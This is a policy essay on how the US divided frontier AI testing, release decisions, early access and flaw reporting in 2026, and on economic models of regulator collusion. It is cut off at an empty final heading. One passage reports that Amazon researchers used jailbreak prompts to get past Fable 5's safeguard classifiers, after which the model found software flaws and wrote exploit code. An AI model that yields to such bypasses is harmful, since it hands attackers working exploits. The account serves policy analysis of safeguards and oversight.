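# Dividing Frontier AI Testing, Release Classification, Trusted Access and Vulnerability Handling Among Separate Institutions

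## The four tasks and the bodies that could carry them out

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and a small number of companies build them. Before such a model reaches the public, someone has to measure what it can do, decide how widely the company may release it, choose who gets it early, and report the software flaws it has found to people who can fix them. In the United States, no federal statute assigns these tasks to anyone.

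Claude Mythos Preview made all four decisions necessary at once. Anthropic, an American AI company, announced the model on 7 April 2026 in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs many firewalls, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model could also write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic engineers with no security training who asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

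Anthropic decided not to offer Mythos Preview to the public. Its Project Glasswing programme gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. OpenAI limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to approved security partners, R&D World (2026) reported. Anthropic has since built newer models, but Mythos Preview still matters because it started the American policy process. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) traces Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, back to the April announcement.

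### What each task takes in and gives out

| Task | Input | Output | Judgement it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability testing | The model, computing time, a set of trial problems | A measurement and its limits | Scientific: does the trial resemble the harm in question? |
| Release classification | The measurement, the model's safeguards, the state of defences | A category that fixes how widely and on what conditions the developer may release | Weighing risks against benefits |
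| Trusted access | The category, and the organisations that want or need the model | A list of recipients and their terms | Choosing people: who would use it well and can guard it? |
| Vulnerability routing | Reports of flaws, many of them unchecked | Checked and ranked reports in the hands of those who can fix them | Speed and secrecy, with some technical triage |

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models but does not license them, provided a fairly pure example of testing. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the model's attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. The network had no active defenders, and the model was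 not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute would not claim that the model could break into a well-defended system. The institute also took no position on release, and Anthropic had already announced its decision by the time the results came out.

Such a test leaves open how many successes in ten are too many, so classification has to settle that. The answer depends on how many real networks lack defenders, how well the model's safeguards hold, and what defenders lose by going without the tool. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore classifying the model, even though the threshold can look like a technical setting.

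The argument for trusted access is that it gives chosen defenders time to make repairs before a dangerous capability spreads to everyone. Lawfare compares it to what some researchers call an adaptation buffer, the gap between the first demonstration of such a capability and its spread. Somebody still has to choose the defenders, and the model's test score is little help because the choice depends on facts about the applicants.

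Routing is different again because a detailed report of an unrepaired flaw gives an attacker most of what they need. The software industry's practice, coordinated vulnerability disclosure, is to tell the maker privately and publish later. Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes the usual timetable as publication 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a repair if the repair comes sooner.

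A body can do any one of these tasks well while the next one goes wrong. Even if the figure of three successes in ten is exactly right, officials can disagree about how to classify the model. One who worries about small firms with nobody watching the network would restrict it, while another who has well-guarded banks in mind might release it, and one of them would be wrong. If restriction is the right choice, the access list can still be corrupt. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and withholds it from the Democratic one. Even if the list is fair and full of competent defenders, they may report flaws faster than maintainers can repair them. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who are often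 volunteers, and they had repaired 75. Some of them asked the company to slow down.

### The candidates

The developer has access to the model first, knows it best and can act the same day. It also has much of the talent, since expertise in testing frontier models is increasingly concentrated in the private sector, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. But the developer has a clear conflict of interest, because it earns money when it releases the model and loses ground to rivals while it waits.

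Among American agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the closest to a specialist tester. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, describes agreements under which NIST receives major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. A press report copied on longform.social lists three more developers. These agreements give CAISI access to the models but leave its testing dependent on the companies' consent. The Commerce Department is also responsible for promoting American business.

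The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems. It knows more than a civilian office can about what hostile states can do. But it also breaks into foreign computers, so it can use unrepaired software flaws and AI models that find more of them. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, published by Tech Policy Press, also criticises the secrecy of the arrangement. It argues that drug approval and vehicle safety involve some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts can examine, whereas the order places the most important judgements about AI inside an intelligence agency.

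The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) handles civilian cyber defence. It can direct federal departments to secure their networks, and its mission extends to the hospitals, utilities and local governments that most need help. Its conflict of interest is milder, but it has reason to lean towards delay because it would take the blame for a successful attack and get no credit for a model released on time.

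The Treasury is a less obvious candidate, yet under the order it leads the new clearinghouse for software flaws, called Gold Eagle. It knows the banks, which are rich targets and can afford repairs. That familiarity may also tempt it to put the banks' software first. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury's 2027 budget request did not specifically ask for money for the clearinghouse.

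UK AISI has the longest record of comparable tests among the bodies here that have published results on Mythos Preview. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* explains that UK AISI has run the same cyber tests since 2023, and that its job was to establish whether the model marked a real change, not to judge Anthropic's motives. Because it doesn't grant or refuse licences, it has little reason to skew a result towards a particular decision. But it relies on developers for access to unreleased models, and a harsh report could make the next one harder to get.

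Private auditors could add testing capacity. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a commentary from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Theo Bearman objects that the order has no apparent role for them and says that government testers alone may not keep up with the flow of models. He also says that outside evaluators have already had trouble reaching conclusions in the short time that companies allowed them. The company being examined controls the auditor's access and time, and if it also pays the auditor, the auditor has an incentive to keep its business.

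Federally funded research centres are run by universities, non-profit bodies or companies for a government sponsor, and they include many of the Energy Department's national laboratories. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues for a new one under the Commerce Department because it could recruit from the same pool as industry and remain independent of commercial interests. However, the department would control the centre's budget, so the centre would not be independent of its sponsor.

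Courts don't test models, and they act late, but a judge works for neither the developer nor the agency and can make officials give reasons. Of the bodies listed here, courts have the smallest conflict of interest but are the least suited to fast technical decisions. A lawsuit over a 30-day review would easily outlast the review. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026, Section 5(c)), so a company would need some other law to sue under.

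### Self-certification and government capture

Self-certification means that a developer tests its own model, judges the result by its own rules and declares the model fit for release. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview came close to this, but the company declared the model unfit. That verdict was cautious and probably right, but it depended on the company's goodwill, and no rule made anyone responsible for checking it.

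Anthropic's own figures show why it is useful to have outsiders check its model's severity ratings. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that outside reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. By 22 May, reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 findings in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. They accepted 90.6% as real flaws but only 62.4% as high or critical. The two measures differ, and the April batch may have held the clearest cases, but the larger sample reflects much less well on the model's ratings.

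Anthropic did publish that figure. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, however, Schneier finds something odd in the data, treats the company's refusal to release details as a big problem, and flatly denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. UK AISI's results give some reason to doubt that denial, since no earlier model had finished its simulated attack, though taking over a network is a somewhat different skill from finding flaws in source code. Anthropic has since opened a public ledger of its findings, which lets outsiders such as VulnCheck, the security company that published *Anthropic Glasswing Receipts*, examine the model's severity ratings.

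The opposite worry is government capture, in which officials use a review to serve political aims, favoured firms or their own agency's mission. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy body hostile to the Trump administration, bases its case on the Commerce Department's decision in June 2026 to apply export controls to two Anthropic models, which removed them from public use. Its story about the party committees is hypothetical, and it concedes that the export controls may have been legitimate. But outsiders have no good way to tell, because the administration has not published the framework it uses. Theresa Payton, a White House information chief under George W. Bush, made a similar complaint in *SCOOP* (2026), a report from the conservative outlet The Daily Signal. She said that nobody really understands what would get a model penalised.

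It is hard to guard against both self-interested developers and vindictive officials. If developers may not judge their own models, someone else needs the power to hold back a very valuable product and, in cyber matters, permission to keep some of the reasons secret. An official with a grudge could use those powers against a developer. The natural protection is to make the review voluntary, as the order does on paper, since Section 3(c) gives no authority for a mandatory licence. But a developer that expects a bad answer can then stay away, which the Congressional Research Service lists among the scheme's weaknesses.

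Moving the decision from a company to a public body does not end the company's influence, because companies can also try to shape the rules before anyone applies them. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked developers for access up to 90 days before release. Trump postponed the signing, reportedly after technology executives objected, and the version he signed allows up to 30 days. The timing suggests that the executives influenced the change but doesn't prove it.

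### What "transition period" means

Much of the argument concerns what to do now, in a "transition period", a phrase people use loosely. Security researchers usually mean a time when attackers gain from AI before defenders catch up. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run, once security reaches a new balance, but warn of a "fraught" interval first. A witness before the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) used the term in much the same way, to describe a period when companies use AI to harden old software while attackers use it to find new ways in. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), reports that organisations it consulted warned that attackers will probably have exploits before fixes come out. An opinion piece in CyberScoop, *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), uses "transitional period" more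 broadly to mean a general window of opportunity for policy.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, which offers a rough way to see whether defenders are catching up. A mailing-list message on Openwall (2026) records an early count.

| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported to maintainers | Known repairs | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 1,499 |
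| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, maintainers repaired about 15 flaws for every 100 new reports, and the backlog roughly tripled. The count probably somewhat overstates the problem, because some reports went out without an independent check and may be false alarms, and Anthropic can miss repairs that maintainers don't announce. Companies that fix their own code also move faster. Mozilla, for example, repaired 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. But users aren't protected until they install the repairs.

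The second meaning is legal and refers to the time before a statute settles who decides on releases. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* describes an "accountability vacuum" that bills before Congress are meant to fill. One such bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set up a market of independent verifiers, according to Fathom, a group that supports it. *Check Before Launch*, from the Washington think tank Third Way, calls for a mandatory review before any frontier model is released to the public. Until one of these proposals becomes law, the executive branch and the developers settle release decisions between themselves.

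The two transitions could end at different times. Congress could pass a law while thousands of flaws remain unrepaired, or defenders could clear the backlog before Congress acts. Here "transition period" means the time when AI finds flaws faster than defenders repair them and no statute establishes who decides on releases. The shortage of repairs justifies emergency arrangements, but they would not automatically end when the shortage does, and Executive Order 14409 has no expiry date.

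## The United States arrangement of 2026 and how it was used

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws and 60 days to design a process for testing models and sharing them early. The testing covers only cyber capabilities, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. By the end of June, before the testing process was due, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold one back.

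### The text of the order

Section 2(d), as printed in the Federal Register, directs the Treasury to form the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle. The Treasury must consult the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cyber policy. The clearinghouse must coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that they are real and decide which repairs come first. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

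Section 3(a) requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to jointly develop a secret benchmark, meaning a standard set of tests, for a model's cyber capabilities, and to settle the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order then assigns "such a determination" to the Director of the NSA, who must consult CISA, the National Cyber Director and the president's science and technology adviser. This could mean that the director sets the threshold, decides whether each model has passed it, or both. If the director only sets the threshold, the order names nobody to apply it. Under either reading, the NSA has the most influence over classification. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company could learn that its model is covered without learning why.

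Section 3(b) of the order describes a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners who will receive the model early. In the text, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although Fortune (2026) described them as a period before broader release. The order classifies models only as covered or not covered. It sets no limit on how long the trusted partners may have a model to themselves, and it does not assign anyone to decide when the public may have it.

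Section 3(c) withholds any power to require licences, but this only prevents an agency from citing Section 3 as its authority for blocking a release. The agency can still use another law, and Section 5(a) expressly preserves agencies' existing powers.

The table sets the tasks against the agencies. Bold type marks an agency that leads, or shares the lead on, more than one task.

| Body | Capability testing | Release classification | Trusted access | Vulnerability routing |
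|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NSA** | Joint lead | Makes the determination | Joint design of the framework | Adviser |
| **Treasury** | Joint lead | No named part in the determination | Joint design of the framework | Leads |
| **CISA** | Joint lead | Adviser | Joint design of the framework; helps hospitals, utilities and others get models | Adviser |
| National Cyber Director | Adviser | Adviser | Adviser | Adviser |
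| President's science and technology adviser | Adviser | Adviser | Adviser | No named part |
| Commerce Department, through NIST | Adviser | No named part in the determination | Adviser | No named part |
| Developers | Receive results "as appropriate" | May ask for a determination | Choose partners with the government | Voluntary |

The NSA has the most delicate combination of roles. It helps build the test, decides which models exceed the threshold, and helps design the scheme for sharing them, even though its own hackers could use the same models.

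Section 2(c) gives CISA the extra job of helping state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cyber tools, including covered models "where appropriate". But Section 3(b) leaves the choice of early partners to developers and "the Federal Government", without naming an agency. CISA could therefore encourage a hospital to apply for access to a model, and whoever chooses the partners could reject the hospital.

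The Commerce Department has the weakest position of any department in the table because the others only have to consult it. It still took the most forceful action of the summer, ten days after the signing.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers. These are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, reserved for selected defenders in Project Glasswing. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through that programme by early June, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

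At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

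Accounts of how long the models were offline differ by a day because there are two end dates. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and that the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19.

On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", and a set of American organisations regained access while Fable 5 remained unavailable. The version with fewer safeguards therefore returned first. This makes some sense, because a short list of known defenders is much easier to monitor than the general public.

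A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026), but the government did not publish it or name the law behind it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the law was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce tell a company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs an export licence for a particular activity. The department has fairly regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

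The letter to Anthropic went much further, since it covered every foreigner in the world. Just Security also describes the power as concerning activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction, and it isn't obvious how a model that finds software flaws would qualify. Commerce may have relied on some other ground, but outsiders can't tell without the letter.

Anthropic, which is not a neutral source, has given the fullest public account of the government's reason. It reports that officials had learned of prompts, found by Amazon researchers, that got around Fable 5's safeguards. Given these prompts, the model identified a number of software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, describes reports that Amazon had shared its findings with the administration and that the White House worried about China gaining access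 to Mythos 5. The two accounts are reasonably consistent, because someone who could remove all of Fable 5's safeguards would have something close to Mythos 5.

Anthropic denies that Amazon's technique, known as a "jailbreak", went nearly that far. It gave the same tasks to weaker models and found that several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same exploit, even its own small Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new, and blocking foreign access to Fable 5 did little to keep this particular ability from China. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and covered only the flaws in one report. The company also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, though a statement from CAISI itself would be stronger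 evidence.

It is also unclear what Anthropic had to do to get its models back. The company trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also causes more refusals of harmless coding requests. It promised government testers expanded early access to both models and safeguards, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for their research. It also agreed to take part in the Treasury's clearinghouse. Anthropic presents these commitments as a mixture of existing work and its own new proposals, but its bargaining position was weak while its best model was switched off. Lutnick's public explanation, quoted in Fortune (2026), was that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, which is too vague to show what the government required.

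Anthropic already had a bad relationship with the administration. Earlier in the year the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, had declared the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use of its models. Just Security mentions speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out. That may be right, but two weeks later officials also restrained OpenAI, though far more gently. OpenAI had signed a contract with the same department.

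### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 June that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributes the request to two White House bodies, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director. A source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Lutnick, who spoke to Altman also on 24 June, wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

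The preview began on 26 June. Neither the government nor OpenAI cited a law that required it. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the preview as a short-term step taken at the government's request, and argues that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from defenders and other users.

OpenAI's own rules would probably have allowed a wider launch. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working attack on its own, so OpenAI judged that it did not reach the company's "Critical" cyber threshold. In the same post, OpenAI cites the model's greater capability as one reason for a phased release. This seems at odds with Altman's public complaint, quoted by the Center for American Progress, that OpenAI had been planning an open launch.

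Accounts also differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the administration was to approve customers case by case, on criteria that remained unclear. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the partners as around 20 government-approved organisations. The difference matters because a government has much more power if it can reject partners than if it is only told who they are.

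On 7 July a source told Axios (2026) that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. The model reached the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and said OpenAI had made many changes along the way. These accounts name officials from the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the White House, but not the Director of the NSA, who has the decisive role under the order.

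### The case for acting quickly

The government had a reasonable case for moving fast in June. Anthropic itself claimed that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts. It also expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Officials then received a report of a successful bypass of Fable 5 within three days of its release. They could not immediately know how broadly the technique would work.

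Wrongly leaving a model available could also do more harm than wrongly withdrawing it. A mistaken withdrawal deprives users of a useful product for some weeks and loses the developer money. But if a dangerous model stays available, an attacker may collect exploits that keep working long after it is withdrawn, and maintainers had repaired only a small share of the flaws that AI had already found. Officials also had no better procedure available, because Congress had passed no law for the purpose and the order's testing process was not due until 1 August.

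TechSpot reports that the administration expected the staggered release of GPT-5.6 to let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments got the model. The public's 13-day wait was a fairly small drawback compared with that benefit, if the agencies used the time well.

This is a good argument for acting on 12 June, but a weaker one for the form the action took. The order removed Mythos 5 from the American defenders who were using it to find flaws, and it barred Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom may have been working on the safeguards. Haste also can't explain the long silence afterwards, because an agency that sends a short letter on a Friday evening can still publish its reasons once the company has fixed the problem.

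### Licensing or voluntary cooperation

The Center for American Progress considers these events de facto licensing. In its view, the administration was deciding what standards a model had to meet, who could use it early and when the public could use it, and the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) used the milder phrase "shadow AI policy" for a series of interventions without clear rules.

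The administration maintains that developers cooperate voluntarily. Axios' source insisted that officials had intervened over GPT-5.6 because of the model's capabilities, and that the administration was not suddenly becoming stricter. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that on 29 September the vice president was still praising work with AI companies as an alternative to regulating them. Fortune reported that OpenAI also called its own participation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation.

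Anthropic had no choice, but the government acted after the release, so the episode looks more like a product recall than a licence. OpenAI's case looks much more like a licence because the company waited for permission, though no known law required it to. The Center links the two cases, arguing that OpenAI had certainly noticed what happened to Anthropic. That is very likely true, but it doesn't establish why OpenAI agreed. Axios' source said the company had been working with officials on the release since before the shutdown.

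Even so, OpenAI knew by late June that the Commerce Department could take a rival's best models off the market with one letter, and a request from the same government is hard to treat as optional. The arrangement in June and July seems to have been voluntary in form but backed by a credible threat. There would be stronger evidence on whether developers were free to refuse if one had turned down such a request and released its model anyway, but neither company did.

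Section 3(c) limits only Section 3, and Commerce appears to have used a different law, so the Center overstates the conflict when it calls the administration's actions a stark contradiction of that provision. The shutdown does conflict with the order's opening section, in which the president refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

### From the August framework to the December deadlines

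In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that it was still unsettled how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model and whether the scheme was truly voluntary. The government then finished the framework but kept it private. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to discuss it with industry the next day. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that an official also said the work had met its deadline.

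On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the framework. Keeping the benchmark secret is reasonable, because developers could train their models to do well or badly on a published test. That reason doesn't apply to the timetable, the criteria for choosing partners or the name of the official who makes the final decision.

By the end of September the White House was putting its weight behind a different arrangement. On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the president's preferred name for AI. The law firm summary in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers of control:

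- Internal controls monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.
- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives reports from the team and the auditor.

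The Accord covers more dangers than the June order, but it moves much of the judging back to the developer. The company designs the controls, employs the team and hires the auditor, and the committee consists of its own directors. Trump described the approach as "self-policing". An outside auditor makes this better than pure self-certification as long as the company can't replace an auditor who writes a harsh report, but the four layers don't include that protection.

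The companies' promises are voluntary, and the Accord says only that turning them into law may make sense "over time". Crowell & Moring warns that the signatories' plan to meet regularly to set standards could raise antitrust problems. None of the four layers determines who gets early access to a model or when it is released to the public, so the unpublished framework presumably still governs those decisions.

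On 4 October Trump added another body, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Department of War's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They have 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. None of the four runs the Treasury, the NSA or CISA, the three agencies with the largest roles in the June order.

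CISA seems to have no public part in the new body. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that the agency was "nowhere to be seen" in the project. A month later, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was still missing from public discussions of the group. Experts told Geller that this absence could hamper the task force's work with infrastructure operators. CISA may be helping privately, but its public absence is odd given its duties under Section 2(c).

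Members of the task force met the six signatories on 3 December and set dates for parts of the Accord, CNA reported, citing a White House statement. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce how they will put their internal controls into practice. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls in place. The commitment is weaker for the board committees, which are supposed to oversee everyone else. The companies "will aim" to have them meet by the same date to review compliance. The timetable is also tight, because an auditor hired at the end of December would have a month before a committee meeting on 31 January, and the standards to audit against might not exist until that day.

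## Arguments for and against dividing the tasks

An obvious remedy for the NSA's overlapping roles under Executive Order 14409 is to give each of the four tasks to a different body. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. A body that profits from one answer will lean towards it.
2. The four tasks tempt their holders in different ways.
3. A body that holds several tasks can hide an error in one behind another.
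4. Separate bodies expose such errors.

Some of these are much stronger than others, and even together they don't quite justify a complete separation.

### Testing the premises

Institutions tend to reach conclusions that benefit them. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is a well-documented example. From 1954 it had to develop nuclear weapons, promote civilian nuclear power and protect the public from radiation. A history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the safety work, describes these duties as in many respects "inseparable and incompatible". Another NRC history records that the AEC gave most of its attention and resources to weapons and promotion. Safety therefore suffered from neglect as well as bias. An agency with one large task and one small one may neglect the small one even if its staff are honest, and testing commercial AI models would be a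 small task for the NSA.

But separate institutions have biases of their own. An agency whose only job is to prevent harm will probably be too reluctant to approve anything. Some economists have suggested using these biases. *Multiregulation and Development* (Laffont, 2000) summarises a model by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole in which officials' rewards depend on the decision that follows from their research. An official who has found a good reason to approve a project has nothing to gain by looking for a reason to refuse it. It can therefore work better to have one official look for reasons to approve and another look for reasons to refuse, much as opposing lawyers do. For release classification, this would mean one team that argues for release, another that argues for restriction, and a decision-maker who belongs to neither.

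The temptations differ from task to task. A tester wants to keep the developer's goodwill, an official who classifies models can punish a company, one who chooses the early recipients can do favours, and one who receives flaw reports can keep some for spying. These differences mostly help to identify which tasks a particular body should not have. The NSA, for instance, could be a good tester but is an awkward choice to receive flaw reports. Not every task needs its own body, however. CISA would face much the same temptations, and use the same knowledge, in choosing which hospitals get a model and which hear first about a flaw.

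A body that reviews its own work can easily hide its errors. Suppose an agency underestimates a model's danger and approves its release, and attackers then use the model to break into power companies. If the same agency investigates the attacks, it can blame some other tool. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) describes a similar arrangement in Canadian aviation, where the Department of Transport once set safety standards, licensed airlines, ran airports and air traffic control, and also investigated accidents. Concern about its independence eventually led the government to create a separate Canadian Aviation Safety Board. However, a combined agency can more easily fix errors that it wants to correct, because the people who see the damage work alongside the people who designed the test.

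The claim that separate bodies expose each other's errors is the weakest of the four. It holds only if the second body can see the evidence, understands it and has some reason to report mistakes. If the NSA told the Commerce Department that a model was "covered" but kept the benchmark and the results secret, Commerce would have to take the NSA's word for it. A body that could run its own tests might find a mistake, but then two bodies would be doing the testing instead of each having a different task.

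### Laffont and Martimort's model of split information

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) formalizes the case for division. Its model has a government, a firm, and either one regulator or two. The firm makes extra money by keeping facts about its business hidden from the government. A regulator can discover some of these facts and is supposed to report them, but it is self-interested, so the firm can offer it something to keep quiet. The government can prevent this by making it more profitable for the regulator to report than to stay silent, and the paper examines how much that costs.

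A single regulator that knows all the facts can work out what its silence is worth to the firm and demand that amount. In Laffont and Martimort's model, the facts are divided between two regulators, so the value of one regulator's silence depends partly on facts that only the other knows. A regulator that wants to make an offer the firm will accept whatever those facts are can demand only the lowest amount its silence might be worth. This makes corrupt deals less profitable and lets the government outbid them more cheaply.

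Laffont's 2000 paper includes a related model, written with Mathieu Meleu, with simpler arithmetic because both regulators look for evidence of the same fact. The example below applies it to an AI developer, using invented numbers. Suppose the developer's AI model is dangerous, and the developer gains $100 million if nobody proves this and can pay the whole sum as a bribe. Each of two tests has an independent 50% chance of producing proof.

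- **One body runs both tests.** It finds proof 75% of the time and could then sell its silence for $100 million. The government has to match that offer, so honesty costs it $75 million on average.
- **Two bodies run one test each.** A body that finds proof knows there is a 50% chance that the other body has found it too, which would make its own silence worthless. A reward of $50 million is therefore enough. Each body finds proof half the time, so honesty costs $25 million per body, or $50 million in total.

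No government would pay its testers this way, but the same logic applies to subtler rewards, such as a well-paid job at the company later.

The result applies only partly to the four tasks, because both bodies in the illustration test the same AI model. If one body tests and another classifies based on its report, the tester's silence keeps its full value, since the classifier has no other way to learn the truth. The result therefore supports having two testers for the same danger more clearly than it supports separating testing from classification. If both testers always found the same evidence, neither could sell its silence, but the second test would add no information.

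Laffont considers the major weakness of such models to be the assumption that regulators don't collude with each other. If the two bodies in the illustration compared findings before dealing with the developer, the cost would go back up to $75 million. This is a problem for AI because testing agencies have good reasons to share results. A partial solution is for each body to submit its findings to the final decision-maker before seeing the other's.

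The related model also assumes that regulators can hide evidence but can't invent it, and that the government wants the right answer. An official with a grudge against a developer would want to exaggerate a danger, which the model doesn't allow. The model therefore addresses capture by developers but is of little help with capture by the government. When Laffont drops the assumption of a well-meaning government, he finds no general answer to whether dividing authority reduces capture.

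The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1993 that if several officials each control a firm, each may demand a separate bribe, and the total becomes excessive. Hiriart and colleagues reply that Shleifer and Vishny take the amount at stake as given and ignore how a government can respond. This reply is fair where the government is competent and honest. But each agency that can delay an AI release could ask for its own concession, such as computing power or early access, without doing anything a court would call bribery.

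Hiriart and colleagues' own model supports a different division, between those who inspect a firm before an accident and those who investigate afterwards. Under this division, an inspector who takes a bribe risks having an investigator uncover both the firm's carelessness and the bribe. This is a good argument for keeping whoever cleared an AI model out of any later inquiry into the damage it caused.

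### Three precedents

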